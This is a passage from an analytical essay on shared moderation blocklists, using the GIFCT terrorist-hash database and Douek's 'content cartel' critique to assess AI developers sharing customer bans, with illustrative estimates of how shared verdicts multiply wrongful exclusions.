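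Judge William Alsup let the case against Meta go ahead in late 2022 (Poritz, *Meta Fails to Shake Performers' OnlyFans 'Bribery' Lawsuit*, 2022), but the performers withdrew the bribery allegation in July 2023. The following month, he dismissed the claims against OnlyFans' owner, a British company, because his court had no jurisdiction over it; he did not rule on the facts (Bloomberg Law, *OnlyFans Wins Dismissal in Instagram Traffic Conspiracy Case*, 2023). In September 2024 he ruled for Meta, finding that the performers had "failed to find any proof" despite ample opportunity (quoted in ClassAction.org's case summary, *Class Action Alleges Meta, OnlyFans 'Blacklisted' Certain Adult Performers*).

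Meta's filing requesting that ruling (Meta, 2024) is one side's account, but some of it is hard to rebut. Meta had offered to hash the performers' images and compare them with the GIFCT hashes, but the performers never sent any images. They had also run into trouble on TikTok, which did not use the database at the time, so the database can't explain everything that happened to them.

This case does not establish that a company used the database against competitors, but it does show how hard it is for an outsider to find out. Nobody offered to check whether the performers' pictures were in the database until the performers sued. Meta searched its dangerous-organisations list as it stood on the day of the search, and also searched documents for past nominations. Alsup ruled in Meta's favour but criticised its "questionable recordkeeping" of that list. A company that can't readily reconstruct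 who was on its list in 2018 will struggle both to clear itself of a false accusation and to find its real mistakes.

### What sharing has achieved

The best argument for the database may be that it helps very small websites such as JustPaste.it, where people can post text and images without opening an account. One man in Poland ran the site alone for years. In the mid-2010s supporters of Islamic State began using it, and he couldn't read Arabic. Someone in that position could remove everything in Arabic, but that would silence many people who had nothing to do with terrorism. With shared hashes, he can remove the specific files that larger companies have identified and leave the rest alone. GIFCT lists JustPaste.it among the services that are connected to the database or in the process of connecting.

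Here a shared blocklist leads to fewer wrongful removals than a company would make alone, and critics who call this a cartel have no good answer to that. But the same example shows that the members who gain most from sharing are also the least able to catch its errors. A one-person site that can't read a document can't review a match either, so it will probably trust other companies' verdicts and delete any file that matches the database.

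Sharing also helps when people removed from one platform move to another. Tech Policy Press' *Platform Convergence and the Limits of Technical Solutions to Counter Online Hate* discusses research by Mitts, which found that extremist content frequently spills over to other services after one platform bans a group. But companies can sometimes take similar action without a common database. The article mentions that the messaging app TamTam removed more than a dozen extremist channels in late 2022, although it was not a member of GIFCT.

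The evidence on livestreamed attacks is suggestive but thin. In October 2019, seven months after the Christchurch attack, a gunman livestreamed his attack on a synagogue in Halle, Germany. GIFCT activated its new procedure, and the video did not go viral the way the Christchurch video had. Douek notes that GIFCT's increased capacity received the credit. That may be right, but comparing two attacks can't establish it. The videos may have started with different audiences, and the platforms had also improved their own systems since Christchurch.

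The response to the May 2022 attack on a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, was less successful. GIFCT activated the procedure again, but a copy of the footage on the video site Streamable drew millions of views before the site took it down. Streamable did not join GIFCT until 2024.

The benefit of sharing can't be judged from the number of hashes. About 13% of the hashes at the end of 2024 were labeled with a particular incident, and four attacks accounted for nearly all of these: a killing in Udaipur, India, in 2022 (40%), Christchurch (31%), Buffalo (16%) and Halle (11%). By these figures, members had stored around 90,000 hashes for Christchurch alone, which shows how much work goes into finding copies of one video. Members could have stopped tens of thousands of copies, or that many could have gotten out, and most likely some of both happened. To measure the benefit, GIFCT would have to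 publish how many uploads its members blocked because of a hash that another member had supplied.

### A file and a person

A hash and an AI threat signal can look alike to an engineer, since both are short strings that one company sends and another checks against its records. But they differ in what a match proves and in the consequences of a false match.

| | Hash of a terrorist video | AI threat signal about a customer |
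|---|---|---|
| What it identifies | A fixed file | A person, or an intention inferred from that person's requests |
| What a match proves | The same or a very similar file is on the service | The same name, card or address has appeared, which is no proof of misuse |
| What the recipient can inspect | The matching file | Often nothing, if the customer is new and the sender withholds the conversation |
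| How it goes out of date | The file stays the same, though its use may change | People change jobs, and cards and network addresses pass to new users |
| Who else it affects | Anyone posting the same file, including journalists | Anyone sharing the trace, such as colleagues on one network |
| Cost of an error | One item disappears from several services | One person may lose several services for every purpose |
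| What a correction requires | Removing the hash and restoring the deleted copies | Reaching every company that received the signal and reopening accounts |

GIFCT's main defence on privacy is the fair point that its database contains no user data. AI developers couldn't use that defence for signals about customers, which are almost entirely user data. Lantern is a closer model for sharing identities. The Tech Coalition counted 31 companies enrolled in it at the end of 2025.

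The JustPaste.it argument applies to AI developers only when they share information about content. A small developer with no biologists on its staff might refuse every question about viruses. If a larger company explained which questions are dangerous and why, the small one could answer more of them, and the virologist might get some help with her vaccine research. If the larger company sent her name instead, the small one would lose a customer without learning which questions to refuse from everyone else.

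GIFCT's members can comment on any hash and have done so for about one in fifty. That low rate is a warning for any arrangement that relies on members to correct each other. AI developers compete fiercely and have even less reason to spend staff time checking a rival's work, so they would probably need a rule like Lantern's that requires them to check shared entries before acting on them.

They would also need better records than Meta seems to have kept. A developer that reports a customer should be able to show later what it sent, when, to whom and on what evidence. If it deletes the evidence, it should also withdraw the report, because a suspicion that nobody can re-examine is much worse when it is about a person than when it is about a video.

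GIFCT's widening criteria are a further reason for caution. GIFCT started with the UN's public list of designated groups and moved to judging behaviour in about five years, through steps that were each reasonable. AI developers would start by judging behaviour, with no equivalent of the UN list to limit their criteria.

The hash model fits jailbreaks better than any other part of AI threat-sharing, because a jailbreak's wording is a fixed text, much like a file. The Forum's members already exchange collections of jailbreaks, which could become a database modeled on GIFCT's, with no names in it.

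## Judging a sharing arrangement by the content cartel critique

In about five years, GIFCT moved from covering groups on a UN sanctions list to covering behaviour such as glorifying terrorism. Douek sees this as one instance of a pattern in how platforms cooperate. She still thinks some cooperation does a lot of good. An arrangement with real oversight would not be a content cartel in her sense, however many companies joined it.

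### How cooperation spreads

The pattern starts with a threat that companies can handle better together. Some people object to centralized censorship, but the threat seems serious enough to justify a system for it, provided the system stays narrow. Later, someone with a different problem cites that system as a success and asks for another like it.

Databases of child abuse images became the model for GIFCT. The US Senate Intelligence Committee, reporting on Russian activity in the 2016 election, then cited the same model when it called for cooperation against foreign influence campaigns. Khanna, the congressman who complained about banned users moving to Twitter, proposed a consortium on disinformation and suggested that it could cover hate speech too. Others wanted a database of deepfakes (realistic fake videos), although some are jokes or teaching material. Each proposal looks like a small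 step from the one before, but the series has moved from images that are illegal almost everywhere to speech that is often legal and that people reasonably argue about.

Citron (2018), in *Extremist Speech, Compelled Conformity, and Censorship Creep*, had already described part of this process. She uses "censorship creep" to mean the expansion of speech rules beyond their original goals, and argues that vague definitions, worldwide enforcement and secrecy all contribute to it. For example, the companies behind the terrorist database promised to include only the most extreme material, but their rules defined terrorist content differently. YouTube's mentioned content meant to recruit for terrorist organisations, while Twitter's mentioned direct or indirect threats of violence. Citron mostly blames the European threats to legislate. Douek pays more attention to how the companies responded. They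 agreed to enforce common standards when they could have competed to build the best detection system.

A narrow sharing arrangement can stay narrow, even while others copy it for broader purposes. Citron points out that the American database of child abuse images had not become a tool for removing anything else, which she credits to the clear definition of the material and the expert organisation that runs the database.

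AI developers may already have their own example of creep. The Forum's agreement was about safety and security, but a year later three of its members were also using the Forum against companies that copy their models. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, welcomed this as a response to espionage. Some of the copying can fairly be called espionage, but copying, unlike bioweapons, also threatens the companies' revenue.

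### What cooperation can achieve

Douek makes a serious case for companies working together. Some campaigns are too spread out for any one company to see. In 2019, investigators at the Digital Forensic Research Lab traced a suspected Russian intelligence operation across more than 30 platforms in nine languages. After a large platform removes its part of such a campaign, smaller platforms may take months to find theirs.

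Removing people from one service can also just move them to another. When the messaging app Telegram purged accounts belonging to Islamic State, the group's supporters went to Riot, an app with less capacity to respond, and when Riot cracked down they went to TamTam, which had even less.

Good detection is also expensive. YouTube spent over $100 million on its system for finding copyright violations, which no startup could match. If governments require every platform to meet the same standard and nobody shares tools, the standard protects large companies from competition. Cloudflare, which provides services to other websites, complained that only big companies could get good detection tools, and that companies increasingly needed those tools to grow. People who oppose cooperation because they dislike concentrated power need to address how not sharing tools can also concentrate it.

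Douek also suggests that a small company could resist private pressure from a government by pointing to an established common process. Emma Llansó, then of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, expected the opposite. Citron quotes her 2016 warning that the terrorist database would "become a target for governments". Both could be right, since a common process may help the weakest member refuse while giving governments a reason to pressure whichever member is easiest to persuade.

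These benefits apply fairly well to AI developers, as the dating-app and Zhipu cases suggest. The cost argument applies only in part, because it supports sharing classifiers and test data with small developers but gives them no particular reason to want a list of names.

### What it costs

A person banned by one company knows whom to blame, but a shared database makes responsibility harder to trace. In *Platforms Want Centralized Censorship. That Should Scare You*, Llansó (2019) objected that the companies using GIFCT's database did not tell people whether it had contributed to removing their posts. Outsiders could not audit the database, and it had no appeal process.

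Douek gives an example of a mistake that might slip through. In April 2019, France's Internet Referral Unit sent the Internet Archive a list of more than 500 web addresses that it considered terrorist propaganda. The list included a page of out-of-copyright books from Project Gutenberg, a large collection of Grateful Dead recordings, and footage from the American public affairs channel C-SPAN. Anyone who opened the links could see the mistake. If the same addresses had been on a shared blocklist, a busy moderator at a small site might never have opened them.

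Douek also worries that cooperation makes decisions look better founded than they are. In 2019 Twitter, Facebook and Google removed accounts that they linked to a Chinese campaign against the protests in Hong Kong. Facebook said it had acted on a tip from Twitter, and Google said its removals were consistent with what the other two had announced. To newspaper readers, it looked as if three companies had reached the same conclusion. But Twitter had removed innocent accounts along with the others, and Google published no examples that anyone could check.

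AI developers could easily fool themselves in the same way. Suppose Developer A bans the virologist, Developer B bans her because A did, and Developer C then hears from both. C may think that two companies independently found her dangerous, when only A looked at the evidence and its reviewer was unsure. Each further ban makes the case against her look stronger without adding evidence. A company that passes on a name should therefore say whether it investigated the person or only heard about them from another company.

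A third problem is that the largest members in effect decide for small ones like JustPaste.it, which lack the resources to check the entries. The Stanford scholar Daphne Keller criticized GIFCT in Stanford CIS's *The Future of Free Speech Online May Depend on This Database*, writing that four platforms had built an opaque and powerful system "applying rules that aren't the law". In a review of Douek's paper for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, James Grimmelmann adds that people have usually tolerated strict private rules about speech because a speaker could take the message elsewhere, and that cooperation removes this option.

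Grimmelmann also fears that content-moderation creep will become surveillance creep, as platforms decide that they can't judge their own users without knowing what those users do on other sites. The danger is greater with AI developers than with social media companies, because a social media post is usually public already, while a conversation with a chatbot may contain a medical worry or an unpublished research idea. If A sends B the virologist's conversations so that B can judge her fairly, B learns things about her that she never chose to tell it. Sharing more evidence makes the decision fairer but also intrudes more on the user, and I doubt any arrangement can avoid that trade-off completely.

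The last problem is a false appearance of agreement. If every platform has the same rule, people tend to assume that each one reached it independently. They also can't compare the effects of different rules. Llansó argues that the internet's strength for free expression is that it is decentralised, which lets sites work differently. Some suit children, and others keep videos that document war crimes. If one AI developer answers the virologist's questions and the others refuse, researchers can eventually study whether the permissive company's customers did any more harm. They can't make that comparison if every developer refuses, so nobody learns whether the refusals were necessary.

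### Five kinds of AI misuse

Douek thinks companies should cooperate when a category of content is illegal and comparatively easy to define, and when finding it takes tools that most of them couldn't practically build alone, though even then she wants oversight. Child abuse images are her obvious case, and footage of extreme violence such as the Christchurch attack may be another. But when the issue is company policy on legal, contestable content rather than sharing technical tools, she thinks each platform should make its own rules openly and defend them.

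All other cases are hard. Whether companies should cooperate depends on how common the content is, how accurate the technology is, whether small companies could build their own, how much harm is at stake, and above all how contestable the category is, especially if it touches political speech. She rejects the simpler rule that companies should cooperate only where no value judgment is involved, because every category involves one.

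The test is hard to pass. Douek lists "glorification of terrorism" among the things that platforms should not settle by presenting a common position, yet most of the labelled hashes in GIFCT's database carry that label.

Applying the test to AI also requires asking whether the companies are sharing a technique or a customer's name. Child abuse images are contraband in themselves, as a scholar quoted by Citron observes, but very little that a customer types into a chatbot is. A category that is easy to judge when companies share methods can therefore be hard to judge when they share names.

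Fraud comes closest to being an easy case for sharing. It is illegal everywhere, hardly anyone defends it as political speech, and it leaves victims and payments that investigators can check. Fraudsters also spread their work across several services. Yet the developers' main agreement may not cover fraud. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* mentions weapons and advanced cyber threats but not fraud.

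Cyberattack tooling is nearly as easy a case when the companies share code and methods. Jotwell notes that technology companies have worked together against spam and security threats for years, and that operations against botnets (networks of hijacked computers) now involve industry partners in dozens of countries. Another company's engineers can also examine malicious software for themselves. But defenders write it too. A tester hired by a bank to break into its systems may ask for the same program a thief would want. Companies shouldn't name her in a warning unless there is evidence that she attacked somebody without permission.

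Douek's factors conflict for weapons-related requests. The possible harm is greater than in any other category, and almost everyone agrees that nobody should build a biological weapon. But the requests are hard to interpret, because a vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack may need to know the same thing about a virus. Developers have a very good case for telling each other how people get around their safeguards and what their newest models can do. It is less clear whether they should share the names of people who asked worrying questions, because the severity of the threat is a reason to act quickly on a name but doesn't make the evidence against that person any stronger.

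Cooperation against influence operations has large benefits but also carries a large risk. These campaigns use many services at once, and an AI developer typically sees the drafting but not the posting. A customer who asks for fifty comments in fifty different voices may be working for a foreign intelligence service or an advertising agency, or may be writing a novel. Mistaken or biased judgments also do the most damage to public debate when they concern political speech. Influence operations are therefore among the harder cases, at least until a campaign has appeared in public and outsiders can examine it.

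Decisions about unwanted competitors belong at the far end, among those that companies should make alone. According to Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026), Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all forbid customers to use their services to develop competing models. Anthropic cut off Windsurf, a coding startup, when OpenAI was about to buy it, and later cut off OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI. Whether or not those decisions were wise, no other company needed to join in. Copying a model through thousands of fraudulent accounts is harder to classify, because the method resembles fraud but the reason for stopping it is at least partly commercial.

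### Nowhere else to go

The most serious complaint against shared exclusion is that it leaves people with nowhere else to go. As an argument, it has four premises:

1. Few suppliers. Only a handful of companies sell a model good enough for the customer's work.
2. Correlated decisions. If one of them refuses her, the others probably will too.
3. Access that matters. Losing the models does her real harm.
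4. No remedy. She can't get a mistaken exclusion reversed everywhere it took effect.

If all four are true for a customer, one company's mistake can permanently shut her out of an important technology. If any one is false, she may still have been wronged, but she has a way to get access.

Current figures on business spending support the first premise. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), published in November, estimates how much businesses spend on models through APIs, which let software send requests to a model. Menlo is not a neutral source, since it has invested substantially in Anthropic, as TechBriefly (2025) reports, and it congratulates Anthropic on going public on the web page that presents the estimates. A slightly earlier survey by another venture capital firm, a16z, produced a very different result, with OpenAI receiving about 56% of what large companies spent. Kharazian (2026), in *New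 Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, uses payment records from business customers of Ramp, his employer.

| What the figure measures | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Producer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of business API spending, 2025 | 40% | 27% | 21% | Menlo Ventures |
| Share of business API spending, 2026 | 55% | 31% | 9% | Menlo Ventures |
| Share of US businesses on Ramp paying each company, October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% | Not given | Ramp |

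These sources disagree about who leads, which is where an investor's bias would matter most, but they agree that a few companies dominate. By Menlo's figures, the top three took 88% of API spending in 2025 and 95% in 2026. Dividing one by the sum of the squared shares converts them into a rough number of equal-sized firms. Ignoring the small share outside the top three, this gives about 3.6 firms for 2025 and 2.5 for 2026.

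Menlo Ventures describes the 2025 figures as shares of API spending, but Brookings quotes them as if they were shares of the entire $37 billion that businesses spent on AI. Menlo estimates that the leading labs took only half of that total in 2025, and 69% of business spending on AI in 2026. The rest goes to companies such as application makers, many of which build on the same few models.

All three leaders belong to the Frontier Model Forum. But market share matters less to the virologist than whether she can find one good supplier that has not heard about her or doesn't care. SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, might be one. It is not among the Forum's six members, and Kharazian found that 6.3% of businesses on Ramp were paying it in October, up 2.2 percentage points in a month. She could lose this option if SpaceXAI joins the Forum's trial with non-members.

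### Models that anyone can download

Defenders of sharing have a good reply to the first premise. The makers of open-weight models publish the trained model itself, so anyone can download it and run it on their own machine, without an account that a company could close.

This alternative has become much better. In March 2026, Brookings judged that GLM-5, an open model from Zhipu, could write code about as well as American models at a much lower price, and expected such models to offer a way around any blockade by the American companies. At the end of the year, the best open-weight models were Chinese and trailed the best closed ones by some months. For most purposes that is a minor hardship, because users still get something about as good as what the leading companies were selling earlier in the year.

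However, businesses still pay a lot to avoid open models. Menlo Ventures puts open models at 19% of usage, up from 11% a year before, but at only 4% of spending. If the two figures cover the same activity, customers pay between five and six times as much for each unit of work on a closed model. Some of that gap may reflect costs that the spending figure leaves out, such as running one's own computers. Even so, customers who could switch and save most of the money choose not to, presumably because closed models are better at the work they care about or easier to use.

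The virologist would face practical problems too. A large model needs expensive hardware, and if she rents it, the obvious providers include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all members of the Forum. Her university may not allow her to use a Chinese model with its data.

This reply also weakens the case for the blocklist. A real attacker can use an open-weight model on the same terms as the virologist, so if the model is good enough to make her exclusion harmless, blocking him is probably pointless. A company can't claim both that its shared blocklist keeps dangerous people away from powerful AI and that blocked people lose very little. It could argue that the last few months of progress matter for building weapons but not for ordinary work, which may be true. But the virologist's work isn't ordinary, and she may need the strongest model for the same reason a weapons developer would.

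### Agreement and imitation

The second premise, that the companies' decisions move together, can be true without a shared list. Over 5 and 6 August 2018, Apple, Facebook, Spotify and YouTube all removed material by Alex Jones, an American conspiracy theorist who ran the website Infowars. Tobias (2018) reports in *Why Infowars’ Alex Jones was banned from Apple, Facebook, Youtube and Spotify* that Apple acted first, dropping five of the six Infowars podcasts. Facebook took down four pages, Spotify removed every episode of his show, and YouTube deleted a channel with 2.4 million subscribers. An Infowars editor called the removals a "coordinated purge".

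The companies gave similar reasons, mostly about hate speech, but nothing in these accounts shows that they had agreed to act together. Douek relates that Mark Zuckerberg decided to remove Jones from Facebook after hearing what Apple had done. David Karpf, a professor of media at George Washington University, told Tobias that it was "herd behavior". Once one company had acted, it was less politically risky for the others to follow, and none wanted to be the last supporting him. Twitter kept him at the time, saying that he had not broken its rules, and Digiday's *Platforms quickly pile on Infowars ban* reports that he tweeted there that he had been "banned from the Internet", with a link to a live video.

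So a person can lose access to several major platforms in two days even if the companies share no list and have made no promises to each other, and abolishing shared lists would not prevent it. Anyone investigating an exclusion has to find out what each company knew. Suppose Developer B bans the virologist a day after Developer A. B's own reviewer may have read her questions and objected, in which case B's decision independently confirms A's. B may have studied A's evidence and found it convincing. B may have heard only that A had banned her and not wanted to be the company that kept her. Or B may have promised to refuse anyone A refused. Only the last case involves an agreement to exclude her, although she loses access to both platforms in all four.

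Sharing matters more among AI developers than among social media platforms because outsiders can't see whom an AI developer has banned. Everybody could see that Apple had dropped Jones, but when A closes the virologist's account, B can't copy the decision unless A tells it. Sharing the verdict reveals her ban to the companies that might copy it, while journalists, colleagues and anyone else who might object still can't see it.

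Citron expected something similar of the terrorist database. The founding companies planned to review each flagged item independently, but she predicted that this might change as they came to trust each other's assessments. Figures showing how often reviewers disagree with the company that sent the warning are therefore better evidence of independent review than a rule requiring it. If the reviewers always agree, either the sender is very accurate or they have stopped checking the flagged items themselves.

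### How much a lost account matters

Many businesses now pay for AI. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of all businesses did so in September, but its data, from Ramp, cover only Ramp's customers and miss free tools and AI features inside other software. Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) cites a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular AI use somewhere in their organisation, but more than a third of the respondents worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

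Adoption doesn't measure how much a customer would lose from a ban. Kharazian found that the median business on Ramp spent $16.32 per employee in October, while the top 1% spent a median of about $10,200 per employee. A ban would be a nuisance for the median business, but within hours it could stop most of the work at a software company near the top of the spending range. The third premise therefore holds for a fairly small group of customers, though it holds very strongly for them.

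The comparison with social media favors the AI developers on this point. Someone banned from Facebook loses the audience there, and a smaller site can't replace it, however well it works. A model is just as useful to the virologist if nobody else uses it, so an obscure supplier with a good product would solve her problem. But a ban from an AI developer ends every use at once, including work that a ban from a social network wouldn't affect. The virologist asked a few questions about one virus, and she also loses help with her statistics, grant applications and email.

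A successful appeal to A does not help the virologist at B unless B also receives the correction. She may not even know that a warning exists, whereas Jones knew which companies had removed him and what reasons they gave. Douek argues that companies which centralise their decisions should also centralise the remedy. Otherwise, even a customer who wins her appeal has to find out for herself which other companies received the mistaken warning.

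## Estimating how many legitimate users would lose access everywhere

No AI developer publishes how many customers it bans by mistake, or how many of those customers then lose access to other developers' models. Any estimate therefore has to combine the limited data companies report with many assumptions. The most useful series begins with Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025), which covers the second half of 2024. Anthropic has published the same three counts for every half-year since.

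| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Successful appeals | Successful, as a share of appeals | Successful, as a share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

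In the first half of 2025, Anthropic reversed about one ban in 690. Its published figures for the second half show a slightly lower proportion. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned almost eight times as many accounts as in the previous six months, and successful appeals rose about 25-fold. Banned users appealed at about the same rate as before but won three times as often. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more generously, or made one large mistake and reversed those bans in bulk. It doesn't break reversals down by reason, so the cause can't be determined from its figures.

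EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports, from the company's stock market filing, that in August and September Anthropic expanded its systems for spotting violations, so the next set of figures may look different again.

OpenAI publishes no comparable totals. The headline figures in its *Trust & transparency* cover government requests for data and reports of child abuse material. The company also files reports under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, but these cover only EU users. *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the reports count warnings as suspensions and can record several actions for one piece of content, so the figures don't show how many people were banned. OpenAI's filing for 2024 describes how staff review violations under the heading for error rates, but gives no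 error rate for account bans.

This makes complaints about OpenAI's bans hard to assess. In November 2026, some ChatGPT users protested that OpenAI had closed their accounts without warning. 凤凰网's *ChatGPT突现封号风波，200美元Pro用户也遭殃* (2026) describes one paying customer who learned that OpenAI had linked the account to one it had closed earlier. The customer denied ever having a second account and appealed, but OpenAI rejected the appeal about an hour later. OpenAI may have been right, since people who do run several accounts would also deny it. According to 每经网's *ChatGPT突然大规模封号，包括付费用户* (2026), OpenAI did not announce how many accounts it had closed.

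Google's closest figures are for advertisers, not users of its Gemini models. It suspended 24.9 million advertiser accounts in 2025, according to Search Engine Land's *Gemini helped Google block more than 99% of bad ads*. Search Engine Land's *Google Ads boosts accuracy in advertiser account suspensions* reports that incorrect suspensions fell by over 80%. Without a starting rate, this could mean a fall from 10% of suspensions to 2%, or from 0.1% to 0.02%.

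### Why successful appeals are not an error rate

The share of Anthropic's bans that are mistakes could easily be several times higher than the rate in the last column of the table, which is about one in 270 for the latest period.

Most banned users never appeal. Anthropic received about 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans in the first half of 2026. If the uncontested bans were wrong as often as the contested ones, the company made about 1.2 million mistakes rather than 42,000.

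That figure is surely too high, because many banned accounts never belonged to an ordinary customer. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes a reseller that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced each one it lost. Fewer than 600 operations of that size would account for every ban in the half-year, and the people running them have little reason to appeal. But the banned accounts can't all be throwaways, because EconoTimes reports Anthropic's estimate that customers who broke its rules brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

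The people who decide appeals can also be wrong, and the outcome depends a lot on who they are. Online platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed since the Digital Services Act took effect, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Independent dispute bodies overturned 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. Anthropic's 398,000 appeals would have produced about 119,000 reversals at the platforms' rate, or 207,000 at the dispute bodies' rate.

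Neither rate would be a fair correction, though. Most of the European decisions probably concerned single posts, and people who go to an outside body tend to have strong cases. Appeals Centre Europe, one of those bodies, reports in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that platforms don't supply the content in most disputes over suspended accounts. Many of its rulings are therefore by default, which doesn't show that the platform was wrong.

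Companies also fix some mistakes without any appeal, so these mistakes may not appear in counts of appeals. In an undated notice, OpenAI admits that a fault caused some accounts to be "incorrectly suspended". Pingoru (2026), a site that archives such notices, dates it to 5 June, and OpenAI restored access the same day. If OpenAI's software had automatically sent its verdicts to other developers, they would have received a batch of false accusations that OpenAI withdrew within hours.

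A rejected appeal isn't good evidence that a ban was correct either. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a customer writing as Madbaron (2026) claims to have appealed immediately after a mass suspension and lost, while people who waited got their accounts back. OpenAI's support staff replied that this ban came a day before the mass suspension and that specialists had reviewed it by hand. An outsider can't tell who is right, but the case would appear in the statistics as a failed appeal.

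A random audit would give a much better estimate. Suppose a company picks 1,000 bans at random, whether or not anyone appealed, and has careful reviewers recheck each one. If they find five mistakes, the error rate is about 0.5%, with a margin of error from roughly 0.2% to 1.2%. Across 11.4 million bans, that would be between 20,000 and 130,000 mistakes, a wide range but far narrower than the present one.

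### How one mistake becomes three bans

For a legitimate user, the relevant number is the chance of being wrongly banned, *p*. Even an exact error rate for bans wouldn't be enough to calculate *p*, because it also depends on how many legitimate users a company has. Anthropic doesn't publish that number with its enforcement figures. As an illustration, if 42,000 of 42 million legitimate users were wrongly banned, *p* would be 0.1%.

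The rest of this calculation uses 0.1%. This figure and the other inputs are illustrative, so the calculation can show which parts of an arrangement do the most damage but can't predict how many people the arrangement will harm.

Take a million legitimate users, each with accounts at Developers A, B and C. If each developer makes its own decisions, and its mistakes have nothing to do with the others', the chance that all of them ban the same person is *p* multiplied by itself once for each developer:

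*p*ⁿ = 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 = one in a billion

Here *n* is the number of developers. Among a million users, the expected number who lose access everywhere is 0.001, so almost certainly none will.

Now suppose the developers share verdicts, and let *a* be the chance that a developer adopts a verdict it receives. Each developer wrongly bans about 1,000 of the million users, and because hardly anyone is on two of those lists, about 3,000 people receive one wrongful ban. A person loses everything if both of the other developers adopt the verdict. The general formula is approximately:

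*n* × *p* × *a*ⁿ⁻¹

If recipients adopt half of what they receive, a quarter of the 3,000 people, or 750, lose access everywhere. If recipients adopt 5%, one in 400 loses access everywhere, or 7.5 people.

If all three developers halve their own mistakes (*p*), the number of people shut out halves, but if all three halve their chance of accepting someone else's mistake, it falls to a quarter. Independent review by the recipient therefore matters more than anything else in the calculation. Even a rather poor reviewer, who upholds one mistaken ban in five, would cut the number from 3,000 under automatic adoption to 120.

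This depends on the recipients deciding separately. If B and C both receive only the word "banned" and handle it under the same policy, they will tend to make the same choice. If they always agree, the number shut out is 1,500 when *a* is 0.5 and 150 when it is 0.05. In the 5% case, that is twenty times as many as when they decide separately, even though neither company is more credulous.

Passing verdicts along does similar damage, because a developer that ignored A's report may adopt it when another developer repeats it. If developers are as likely to adopt the repeat as the original, the number of people shut out doubles from 750 to 1,500. With 5% adoption, the number rises from 7.5 to about 22.

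Adding members can lower or raise the number of legitimate users who lose access everywhere, depending on how often developers adopt each other's verdicts. At an adoption rate of one half, the number falls from 750 per million with three developers to about 190 with six, because a wrongly banned user has more chances to find a developer that doesn't adopt the ban. At a rate of 90%, it rises from about 2,400 to 3,500, because each new member adds mistakes that the others rarely check. The two effects balance at an adoption rate of about 79%. Expanding an arrangement is therefore fairly safe only if its members check the verdicts they receive.

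### Mistakes that coincide without any sharing

The one-in-a-billion figure underestimates how often legitimate users would lose access everywhere even without shared blocklists, because developers' mistakes are not independent. The virologist's questions alarm Developer A for reasons that would probably alarm B and C as well.

Suppose instead that 10,000 of the million users do legitimate work that looks dangerous, that each developer has a 10% chance of banning any one of them, and that nobody else is ever wrongly banned. Each developer still wrongly bans 1,000 users, so *p* is still 0.1% on average. But ten people now lose access everywhere even without sharing, ten thousand times as many as before.

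Sharing still greatly increases the number of these users who lose access everywhere. If recipients adopt half the verdicts they receive, about 820 do, or one in twelve of the people doing such work. If recipients adopt 5%, about 42 do. Sharing now multiplies the harm by about 80 rather than 750,000, but it hurts about as many people, and nearly all of them are now researchers like the virologist.

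Some causes of shared errors already exist. OpenAI's 2024 filing and Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describe comparing uploaded images with databases of known child abuse material. If both databases contained the same wrong entry, both companies could flag the same innocent picture. Their text classifiers are less likely to make the same mistakes, because each company builds them from its own models, which in Anthropic's case means Claude.

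Researchers have studied this problem mostly in hiring, under the name algorithmic monoculture, which means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction* describes Kyle Behm, whose job applications kept failing. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) recounts that he eventually learned the firms were all using the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently detected his mental health condition and marked him down for it.

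Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to measure such cases in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022). They call it a systemic failure when every system fails the same person, and their measure divides the observed rate of systemic failure by the rate expected if failures were independent. In the example above, ten people are shut out and the expected number is 0.001, so the ratio is 10,000. In their experiments, training systems on the same data reliably made failures coincide more often.

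They also point out that universal rejection can be justified, as when someone who has not passed the bar exam applies for jobs as a lawyer. Similarly, a high ratio among banned AI users could mean that developers keep banning the same legitimate virologists or the same criminals. An investigator would have to look at the cases to find out which.

A shared blocklist can cut off more legitimate users than a shared algorithm. If three developers used the same classifier, they would all wrongly ban the same 1,000 people, who would lose access everywhere. If they used different classifiers that each wrongly banned a different 1,000 people, and automatically adopted each other's bans, 3,000 people would lose access everywhere. The blocklist combines every member's mistakes, which removes the main advantage of having several developers judge separately.

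Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, give another reason to value a separate judgment. They prove that when several decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, their decisions can become worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than what any of them would have used alone. This is roughly because a second, noisier opinion contains information that a repeat of the first doesn't. The theorem doesn't carry over directly, because it concerns firms competing for the best applicants, and an AI developer doesn't run out of accounts. But it counts against the argument that B should defer to A simply because A has better investigators.

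### What sharing does to abusers

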